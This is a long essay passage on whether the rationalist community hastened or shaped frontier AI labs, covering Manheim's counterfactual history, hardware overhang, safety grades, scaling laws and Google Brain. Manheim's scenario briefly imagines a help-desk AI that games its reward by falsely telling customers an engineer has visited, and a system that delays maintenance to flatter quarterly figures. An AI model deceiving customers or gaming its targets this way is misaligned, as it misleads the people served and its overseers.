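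Amodei is the hardest case, and he matters most in explaining how belief led to training runs. His contacts with Yudkowsky's institute go back to 2011, so it plausibly influenced his fears directly. His faith in scale seems to have come from elsewhere. He has said in interviews that while working on speech recognition at Baidu, he noticed that bigger networks and more data kept giving better results.

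Yudkowsky's institute did not advocate scaling. Wei Dai, a commenter on Ngo's first post, describes its plan as building a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. Ngo suspects this is an overstatement and replies that the institute planned to start with theory, not by spending "a lot of money and compute" on systems nobody understood. Paul Christiano, who had written on LessWrong since 2010, is the closest to an exception. He argued that AGI might arrive without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, which made existing methods worth taking seriously. He joined OpenAI but, by Ngo's account, opposed Amodei's plan to scale up the language models.

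If the community brought the date forward, it therefore did so more by helping people who already had the ideas of AGI and scale find funding, and by giving them a reason to hurry, than by supplying those ideas.

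## The case that the labs' character changed more than their date

If rationalist networks mainly helped people who already wanted AGI to find money, then without those networks other people would have run the first frontier labs. A third view holds that this change in leadership would have mattered more than the delay. On this view, technology companies would have started later and soon caught up, but they would have cared much less about safety.

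Manheim's imagined history is the fullest version of this view. It is a reply to people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruists for starting the race and tend to assume the world would have had more time to make AI safe without them. Manheim thinks the world would have had only a little more time and would have wasted it.

### Manheim's history, year by year

In this scenario, cloud companies start selling the first large language models in 2021, with abilities somewhere between GPT-2's and GPT-3's. The companies leave customers to deal with false or offensive output. They see little reason to train models on human ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped develop and that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Businesses use the models to negotiate with suppliers and run help desks, and nobody plans to make them much bigger.

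Hobbyists are the first to try, using stolen data. Their larger models are clearly better, but they can't afford to continue, and the big companies quietly take over the idea. By 2025 the companies are training models with as much compute as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They match the size of GPT-4 in 2026 and reach what Manheim calls "GPT-6 level" in 2027. By 2028 AI progress has mostly caught up with the timeline in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

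ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the companies in the story are roughly three years late at both points. They then make up most of that delay in about two years.

In a world without the rationalist community, safety problems are first treated as ordinary business problems. A telecoms company rewards its automated help desk for closing complaints quickly, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and its suppliers sell it better monitoring. A system in charge of warehouse robots delays maintenance until just after the quarterly figures are in. A few labs begin to study why their systems hit targets in ways nobody wanted, but only because breakdowns cost money. By the time anyone worries about losing control, the models are running much of logistics and finance.

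### Hardware overhang

The rapid catching up depends on a hardware overhang, which is computing power that is available and affordable but not yet used for large AI models. The term originally referred to running AI rather than training it. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when somebody develops the software for the first one. In Manheim's story, which applies the idea to training, chips keep improving for other customers while nobody trains large models, so the first company to try can skip several generations.

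Epoch AI gives an example of how much a late starter could gain. GPT-3's original training run took two weeks, but it would take less than two hours on Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Musk's company xAI. A company that discovered scaling with access to Colossus could use a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3 did in just over a week. But xAI built Colossus to train language models, and nobody would have had much reason to build it if nobody were training large ones.

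Faster chips also account for only about a quarter of the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, measured on a logarithmic scale. That compute has risen about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which Epoch AI split into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). The rest of the growth came from decisions to buy more chips and run them for longer. A late starter could make those decisions all at once if someone approved the money.

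Manheim's prices look optimistic for the same reason. In the story, a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, instead of $100 million or more. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. Four years at that rate would cut $100 million by a factor of 4.9, to about $20 million. Better training methods would have to cut the cost by another factor of four to reach $5 million, and few people in the story's world would have been looking for them.

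Even the 49% comes from a world where AI companies were buying chips. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the progress partly to "specialized design for AI workloads". Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a further tenfold gain from switching to less precise numbers on tensor cores, circuits that chipmakers added mainly for neural networks.

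People who expect an overhang reply that video games pay for chips too. One of them, commenting on the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, worked out what a three-year pause in large training runs would do:

- Three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, give a factor of 64.
- Better methods give at least the same again, which makes 4,096.
- Budgets that double every year add a factor of eight, for a total of about 32,000.

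The first figure is far too high. At 49% a year, three years of progress gives a factor of 3.3, and replacing both 64s with 3.3 cuts the total to under 90. The other two figures assume that AI labs keep hiring and earning. As the essay argues, chip research, better methods and new recruits all depend on demand from those labs. Demand from games would keep chips improving, but more slowly.

History offers little support for a full catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for a technology that stopped improving for some outside reason and later jumped back to its old trend. He found no good case. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not improve significantly until 1963. Then drivers fitted jet engines, which engineers had been improving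 for aircraft, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Jet engines improved without record-breaking cars because those cars are a negligible part of the market for them. But AI is a major part of the market for graphics chips and the whole market for TPUs, the chips that Google designs for neural networks.

Manheim's story accounts for the supply of chips by adding another change to history. In it, regulators and pandemic shortages push ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, to license its technology to several other firms. This change is unrelated to rationalists, and without it the AI companies would wait longer for their hardware.

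Catching up also requires that progress doesn't depend on a long series of lessons, each building on the last. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a lab that stops for a while returns to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace, so after a three-year stop it stays three years behind where it would have been. The real effect is somewhere in between, but there are several reasons to favour the second model. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and each generation of models also brings in revenue, recruits and user data.

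Most of this work is about government bans. Recovery from neglect could be faster, because neglect doesn't frighten investors away for years afterwards, as a ban can. It could also be slower, because labs emerging from a ban still know what they want to build, whereas Manheim's companies have to discover it. Some catching up is likely, because chips would have improved and a profitable company can raise its budget quickly. But recovering nearly three years of delay in two years looks too optimistic, so the third view probably understates the effect on the date.

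The overhang argument also warrants caution because anyone who helped to speed up AI has an interest in believing that a delay would have disappeared anyway. According to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, some people worried about AI used the argument to justify advancing quickly, so that no backlog of hardware could build up. The page calls this "a pretty bad argument".

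### Objections and replies

The commenter who called Yudkowsky's introductions a catalyst thought Manheim's counterfactual changed too much. The commenter expected a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them to look much like the real one by 2025, with different people and companies in the lead and progress perhaps six months to a year behind. The commenter also expected less attention to catastrophe and less alignment research, so the commenter and Manheim disagree far more about the date than about the direction in which the labs' character would have changed.

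Manheim replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined and underrate founder effects, the lasting influence of an organisation's founders on how it behaves. As evidence, Manheim pointed to the "tremendous difference" between companies that started out worried about safety and those that didn't. Manheim added that the commenter was assuming that technologists pay attention to risk by default.

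Another commenter suggested that a company like Replika, which sells AI companions, would have discovered large language models on its own because customers would have wanted smarter companions. The commenter added that suicides among customers would have led the government to ask what values the models had. Manheim answered that Replika's early chatbots used an older design that didn't scale well, and that the company soon replaced it with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The commenter then conceded that the government was unlikely to have stepped in, given how little anyone had done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots.

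Manheim also doubts that clever behaviour by the models would have caused alarm. Engineers who regard a model as a text-predicting tool see its failures as an error rate to reduce, and Manheim notes that some intelligent people still argue this way after years of hearing the opposite.

The story shows that a world without rationalists wouldn't necessarily have more time for safety, but each extra requirement, such as ASML's licences, makes the story as a whole less likely. It also exaggerates the contrast in the labs' character by removing everybody's belief in AGI. Without the rationalists, Hinton or the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell might still have become worried and said so. Manheim's claim about founder effects is easier to check, because only some real companies have ties to these networks.

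### Companies with and without the ties

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices. Seven outside experts set the grades, which include these:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
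| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three labs with rationalist or effective altruist links in their early history score highest, partly because of what the index measures. The institute campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, so its standards resemble those of the people who influenced these labs. But the gap between companies varies by category. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba are close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms, which include privacy and lawsuits over users' suicides, but far behind on testing for dangerous abilities. If the networks mattered, the gap should be widest on the risks their members worried about most, and it is wide on risk assessment.

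The three leaders also have the most capable models to test and plenty of money, which could explain some of the gap. But Meta has plenty of money and scores much lower. xAI doesn't fit a simple account of founder effects, since Musk feared AI before most of his rivals did, yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A worried founder is evidently not enough, and the staff whom OpenAI and Anthropic recruited from these networks may have mattered more.

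**Published risk policies** have the clearest origin. These documents set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR with introducing the idea in 2023. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and it grew out of a research centre founded by the LessWrong writer Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. METR's first comparison of the policies, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it had added nine more, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI (METR, 2025). Most of the companies had promised a policy at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a Californian law now requires large developers to publish one.

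Governments might well have demanded something similar after ChatGPT, as they do for medicines and aircraft. They had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons and hacking. But Amazon's and Microsoft's policies also cover AI that automates AI research, a danger much closer to Yudkowsky's old interest in self-improving machines. A cloud company seems unlikely to have listed that danger unprompted.

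Some of the copies are weaker than the originals. All three of the earliest policies set conditions for halting the development of a model, but the policies of Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver do not. Cohere's is mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory output.

**Safety teams** have also spread, but their work differs between labs. In the institute's survey, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several groups studying, among other things, how models work internally and whether they pursue the right goals. Meta now has a team with "alignment" in its name. Z.ai reported a safety centre with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. This resembles the safety work Manheim imagines at a purely commercial lab.

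**Unusual company structures** have hardly spread. Anthropic gave the power to choose a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority, to a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit foundation still controls the business. In April 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to the public as well as its shareholders, but it dropped that status in May 2024. The other six companies are ordinary businesses or parts of one. They include Google DeepMind, which has the oldest rationalist links, so those links alone don't produce an unusual structure.

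Competition has since reduced some of these differences. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four have also reversed earlier bans on military use. A founder effect can therefore fade, just as a delay can shrink, and the third view requires the founder effect to outlast the delay.

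Some of the change in character has lasted so far. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. No company in Manheim's story would have thought to make such an offer. The Future of Life Institute points out, however, that each would act only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

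## GPUs, large datasets and early scaling results

To train a large model, a lab needs fast chips, a great deal of data and some reason to expect that a bigger model will work better. With one partial exception, none of these came from people who feared AGI or were trying to build it. If any had, the claim that frontier AI would have arrived anyway would be doubtful even before considering founders or investors. Gamers, internet users and engineers with ordinary commercial aims supplied nearly all of what was needed, and most of it was public by the end of 2017.

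### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

A neural network spends most of its running time on multiplication. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a parameter and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 nodes needs a million multiplications for each example, and all of them can be done at the same time.

A computer's main processor, the CPU, is poorly suited to this work. It has a few powerful cores, and much of its circuitry manages instructions and stores recently used data. A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, which also takes a huge number of small, similar, independent calculations. Its designers therefore fill the chip with simple arithmetic units.

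For years, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to express the problem as a graphics task. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs that run on its cards. Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng used it to train neural networks at Stanford (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). Their card, a GeForce GTX 280 made for gamers, had 240 cores, compared with two in the CPU they tested it against.

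The speedup depended on limiting transfers to and from the card. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers on it, the job took about 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time was spent moving data. So they kept the network's parameters on the card throughout training and loaded the examples in large batches. With a network of 45 million parameters, the card then processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. For a network of 100 million parameters, training time fell from several weeks to about one day. The published networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters.

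Their stated reason was that researchers who wanted better applications were limited to small models because large ones took too long to train. Andrew Ng, the senior member of the group, later became known for comparing fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes two ways researchers were getting more computing power: "scaling out" across many machines in a cluster and "scaling up" with graphics chips. If CUDA had come later, some of the GPU work would have moved to clusters and cost more.

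### AlexNet

The partial exception is the work of Dan Cireșan and colleagues at the Swiss institute where Legg had written his thesis. In 2010 they used GPUs to train plain neural networks of a kind known since the 1980s, and set a record for reading handwritten digits. The following year their networks recognised German traffic signs better than people did. The rationalists had no part in this work, but ambition for AGI played some part, since Schmidhuber was a co-author.

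AlexNet is the image network that led to the auction of Hinton's company. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's top five answers for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The network had about 60 million parameters, fewer than the largest that Raina and colleagues had trained three years earlier. Krizhevsky wrote the GPU code himself and trained the network in five to six days, using a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. He needed only two GTX 580 gaming cards, so cost had clearly not held others back.

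In their paper, the three researchers said they expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. This is the basic idea of scaling, and they stated it three years before OpenAI existed.

### Pictures and text

AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which came from ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had started building this dataset in 2007 to improve computer vision, because she thought her field paid too much attention to algorithms and too little to data. Her team gathered images from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each picture showed. The team had grants from the US National Science Foundation and from companies including Google and Microsoft.

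Text is easier to collect because it needs no labels. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which the document already contains. People filled the web with text to sell things, argue and share what they knew, and search engines had copied most of it by the early 2000s. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had sold an advertising company to Google, set up and funded Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives them away so that people without a search engine can use them too.

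OpenAI also used other people's work. The text for its 2020 scaling study came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers kept only links with at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. The people who upvoted links in 2015 weren't trying to bring about AGI or prevent it, but their votes helped select a dataset of 20.3 million documents with about 16 billion words.

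### Bigger was better before OpenAI

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were already online, yet most researchers in language processing still tested their methods on a million or fewer. They trained several methods to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Training data for this task is free because any well-edited text shows the correct choice. The methods kept improving as the training data grew to a billion words. Raina and colleagues later cited this result as evidence that a simple model with far more data can beat a sophisticated one.

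Google went much further six years later. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues built a model from up to two trillion tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. That is about 87 times as much text as OpenAI used in its 2020 study. The model was a table with up to 300 billion entries, rather than a neural network. It recorded how often short runs of words, called n-grams, occur. To estimate the chance that "tea" follows "a cup of", a program divides the count for "a cup of tea" by the count for "a cup of". If the longer phrase never occurred, the program falls back on a shorter one and applies a penalty, a method the team named Stupid Backoff.

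Before LessWrong opened, a 2007 Google paper already had the phrase "large language models" in its title. The models were made large to improve translation, but they were tables of counts, which can't treat "a mug of tea" as similar to "a cup of tea" or do much beyond scoring short phrases. Google had the text, the machines and the commercial motive, but it lacked a method for building more capable models.

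By 2017 deep learning was well established, and Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) at Google ran a similar test with photographs, which they reported in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained networks on 300 million images from a collection related to the data behind Google's image search, then adapted the networks to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. Software had labelled the images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain, and performance had not levelled off at 300 million. Larger networks benefited more from the extra images than smaller ones did.

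Training took two months on 50 GPUs, and the researchers ran out of time and stopped less than halfway through the planned schedule. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 47 times as much compute as OpenAI used to train its first GPT model a year later.

### Baidu's power law

A team at Baidu turned these scattered results into a formula. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) asked how much data and computing power a given improvement in a product would require. They observed that new network designs tend to depend on unreliable flashes of insight. Collecting more data and buying more machines is less risky if someone can forecast the improvement.

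They took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task they cut the training data into portions, starting in some cases from a thousandth of the whole or less and roughly doubling each time. At each portion they searched for the size of network that did best on examples it had not seen. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many cards. In every task the results followed a power law:

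error = a × mᵇ

Here *m* is the number of training examples and *error* is measured on new examples. The constant *a* depends on the task and the network. The exponent *b* is negative, so the error falls as *m* grows, and a more negative *b* makes it fall faster.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 10% of letters wrong after training on 1,000 hours of recordings, and *b* is −0.3. Since 1,000 to the power −0.3 is 0.126, *a* must be 10 ÷ 0.126, or about 79. With 10,000 hours, the formula gives 79 × 0.063, which is 5%. With 100,000 hours, it gives 2.5%. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error, so each halving takes ten times as much additional data as the one before.

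Hestness and colleagues found very different exponents for different tasks. The last two columns of this table follow from the formula:

| Task | Exponent *b* | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
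| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

For the two language-modelling tasks, "error" means cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word or character that came next. It can't fall to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, so the last entry in the table may be unattainable.

The law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. A network does no better than guessing when it has very little data, and with enough data its error should flatten out at a level that no model can beat. The network also has to grow with the data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at about 860 hours.

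Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered *a* but did not change *b*. A new design gave a one-off gain, after which progress continued at the same rate as before. The researchers told chip designers that each faster generation of hardware should bring a predictable gain in accuracy.

Several groups with no particular interest in AGI also found this pattern, as expected from research on multiple discovery. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists three other studies, from 2015 to 2018, that found power laws relating error to the amount of training data.

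### What OpenAI's version added

OpenAI's account appeared in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted three formulas for the loss, which they call *L*:

- L = (N꜀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (D꜀/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data
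- L = (C꜀/C)^0.050, where C is the compute, divided in the best way between a bigger model and more training

N꜀, D꜀ and C꜀ are constants. Each formula applies when the quantity in it is the only limit on the model's performance. The formulas are Baidu's power law in different notation. For data, *b* is −0.095, almost the same as Baidu's figure for predicting characters. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

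Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge Baidu's work as perhaps the closest to theirs, but they disagree with it about how much data larger models need. Baidu had found that the amount of data must grow faster than the size of the model. OpenAI found the opposite, that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Their results implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times bigger and process only about twice as much text.

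"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised building much larger models straight away, without waiting for more data. This advice was partly wrong, because DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. But it gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of any model in the study.

The formulas did not guarantee that this would work. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws for data and compute would contradict each other at very large scales, so at least one had to fail. They roughly estimated that this would happen at 10,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though the figure could have been off by a factor of ten either way. They speculated that language models might have little left to learn from text by then. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025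 with more than 500 times the estimated amount of compute.

Unlike the earlier papers, this one has rationalist and effective altruist ties. Amodei guided the project. The acknowledgements include Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which is a large funder of effective altruist causes. Kaplan and McCandlish later helped Amodei found Anthropic.

Even so, the idea had appeared at Baidu first. Hestness and colleagues cite Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech system, as an earlier case of errors falling along a power law as data grew, and Amodei was the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper. OpenAI's scaling laws are therefore weak evidence of a second, independent discovery, since Amodei contributed to both companies' work. They fit his account of having noticed the effect at Baidu. Without the rationalists, Baidu would still have had its speech system and its power law,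 but it is less clear that anyone would have written the 2020 paper as a plan of action.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, does about 200 times as much work as the company's 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the price after inflation, or about 37 times as much work per dollar. That is an average gain of 49% a year, the same rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips in general since 2023. A comparison of two chips is weak evidence, and Nvidia already had AI customers in mind for the P100. Still, it gives no sign that this pace of improvement depended on the boom after ChatGPT.

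GPU performance per dollar improved unevenly. It barely changed between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation took over the market. A company planning a large training run could save a lot of money by waiting for the right year.

Training compute has grown far faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

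Two training runs show how much of this growth came from spending. Google's neural translation system took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train in 2016. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 76,000 times as much. If computation per dollar rose 37-fold in between, a factor of about 2,000 remains, most of it from higher spending.

The translation system was built two and a half years before OpenAI surprised people with GPT-2 in 2019, and it used more than three times as much compute. The company behind it didn't need to believe in AGI to put that much compute into a product that translated French into English.

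### Available for years and mostly unused

This supports the first two premises of the case that frontier AI would have come anyway, and extends them to the data and the first evidence that scaling works. But for long periods hardly anyone took advantage of the GPUs, datasets and scaling results, though they were open to everyone.

Researchers in 2001 were testing on a million words, although hundreds of billions were available. AlexNet came five years after CUDA, although training it took only two gaming graphics cards. Over the next five years, GPUs became more powerful and networks grew larger, but the largest standard image dataset stayed at about a million pictures. Sun and colleagues asked other researchers about this and found that nearly everyone expected more data to help, but very few had spent time collecting it.

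Epoch AI has suggested that 2010 to 2018 was a "compute overhang", in which experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Developers scaled up quickly until their training runs reached about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but the explanation fits the slower growth in the largest training runs after about 2018. Language models started from a low base. Their training compute grew almost tenfold per year after the transformer appeared in 2017, and caught up with that of the largest systems of other kinds only around 2020.

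Someone could also test scaling and draw the wrong conclusion. Before Sun and colleagues, another team had trained networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that the gains in object detection levelled off. Sun and colleagues think this was mainly because the networks were too small to benefit. A manager who saw only the earlier result would have had good reason to stop.

Baidu's figures were similarly discouraging, at least for language. With ten times the data, a speech recogniser makes half as many errors, while a model that predicts words improves by 14%. A company deciding where to invest would sensibly have picked speech. Hestness and colleagues remarked that language models would need significantly more data to get significantly better. Kaplan and colleagues found equally small exponents but reached a bolder conclusion, partly because they suspected that smooth, modest gains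 in prediction could hide large changes in what a model can do. The scaling laws did not establish this. People who already expected general-purpose AI had more reason to bet on that possibility than people who sold speech recognition.

The preconditions therefore limited how early a model like GPT-2 could have appeared. Enough compute was in use by 2016 and enough text was available long before, but the transformer wasn't published until June 2017. OpenAI announced GPT-2 twenty months later, a short gap compared with others in this history. Other labs might have taken longer. In Epoch AI's data, Baidu's first language model trained with more compute than GPT-3 dates from December 2021, four years after Baidu published the power law.

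## Google Brain from 2011 to the transformer and after

The transformer was the last precondition to arrive, and it came from Google Brain. Brain employed people who hoped for general AI and, for a while, a few who worried about it, but the transformer grew out of a long effort to make machine translation better and cheaper.

### A billion connections

In early 2011 Jeff Dean, who had written much of Google's core software, ran into Andrew Ng in a company kitchen. Ng was consulting for Google and had helped start Project Marvin, a neural network experiment there funded by X, Google's lab for speculative projects. According to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), Dean joined using the 20 percent of his working time that Google set aside for side projects, then suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. Engineers soon began calling the project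 Google Brain.

As a student in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on training neural networks across 32 processors, which he thought would be enough for impressive results. He told Patel in a 2025 interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that networks turned out to need about a million times more compute before they worked on real problems. He estimated that this much compute became available around 2008 to 2010.

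Ng's interest in general AI came from the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins, who popularised the idea that a single learning algorithm accounts for most of what the brain does. In an interview described in the LessWrong post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, Ng said this idea had pushed him as a young researcher towards areas that could lead to general AI, though he still thought AGI was far off. Dean took the comparison with the brain less literally, telling The Register (2014) that the team had neuroscientists so it could be "biologically inspired" but was not slavish about it.

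In public, Dean and Ng gave a modest reason for the work. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012), they wrote that more accurate machine learning would make everyday tasks easier, and mentioned bad translations and poorly transcribed speech. They also suspected that much larger networks would be more accurate, and had trained one with more than a billion connections when most networks in use had 1 to 10 million.

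*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes that network. The researchers trained it on one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had to reduce each picture to a summary and then rebuild the picture from it, so training favored summaries that kept what mattered most. After three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, one node responded strongly to faces. Used as a face detector, it was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Another node responded to cats, which made the project famous.

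Google had no GPUs in its data centres at the time, so the team used many ordinary processors together. It spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, ran several copies on different parts of the data, and combined their updates. Dean had compared both ways of dividing the work in his 1990 thesis.

This was a deliberate bet on size. Dean and Ng ended their post by noting that a human brain has around 100 trillion connections, which left "lots of room to grow". A few months later, AlexNet did far more to change the field, though it had about a seventeenth as many parameters and ran on two gaming cards.

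### Speech recognition and the TPU

Brain's first big success was in speech recognition. The team replaced part of Google's existing system with a neural network and got the largest improvement in 20 years. Lewis-Kraus reports that when Brain had fewer than ten people, the head of X credited it with covering the whole lab's costs. According to Fortune (2016), by late 2016 the team had created more than 1,000 deep learning projects, which had improved products including YouTube, translation and photos.

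Better speech recognition also threatened to overwhelm Google's computing capacity. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain that Google had considered special chips since 2006 but had always decided against them, because the few programs that needed special hardware could run on spare capacity in its data centres at almost no extra cost. In 2013 someone at Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres.

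Google therefore designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres 15 months later. The chip did little except multiply large tables of 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise than those used in training but need much less circuitry and energy. It ran neural networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of the time. The first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, so Google kept buying GPUs to train them.

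Ordinary products also took up most of the chip's time, so Google would have needed it even if nobody there had ever mentioned AGI. In July 2016, 61% of the TPUs in use ran simple networks, such as one that helped rank search results, and 29% ran recurrent networks, including part of Google Translate. Another 5% ran image recognition and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go.

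### Neural translation

Translation was harder for neural networks than image recognition, because sentences vary in length and a word's meaning can depend on distant words. In September 2014, three groups published ways to handle this within about a week of each other. One was at Google, and the others were academics in Canada and Germany.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a Google translation system made of two neural networks. The first read an English sentence and condensed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second turned that list into French. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, compared with 33.3 for an older method that translated phrase by phrase. Lewis-Kraus reports that the Google system struggled with sentences of more than about seven words, although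 Sutskever and colleagues had found no difficulty with long ones.

The Canadian group, which included Bengio, addressed the problem of the fixed-length list differently, by letting its network look back at every word of the original while writing each word of the translation. The researchers called this attention, and the transformer is built on it.

Hinton had expected follow-up work such as machine translation to take at least five more years, but Google turned the research into a product in two. In early 2016 Dean and Corrado proposed rebuilding Google Translate around a neural network. Macduff Hughes, who ran Translate, thought the rebuild might take three years. A month later, a test on English and French showed a gain of seven BLEU points, more than twice what Hughes's team had managed in four years. Hughes stopped all work on the old system. The engineers asked for 2,000 more GPUs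 and got them in ten days. Google began switching users to the new system that autumn.

Google spent all this on a translation service that brought in almost no revenue. Managers saw translation as a way into markets such as China and India, and Brain's members saw it as a step towards an assistant that could hold a conversation.

Baidu appears to have been a few months behind Google. In June 2016 it published a translation system with a similar design, whose scores matched those Google had reached internally in February and March. Mike Schuster, who led the Google project, had taken it on believing that if Google didn't make the method work at full scale, someone else would.

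Brain was also still trying to make networks bigger. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer, Hinton, Dean and others published a mixture-of-experts model with up to 137 billion parameters. This kind of model contains many small networks, called experts, and another network that picks a few of them for each word. The rest stay idle, so the model can grow without needing proportionally more compute. It beat Google's 2016 translation system using slightly less compute, but it still read sentences one word at a time.

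### How the transformer works

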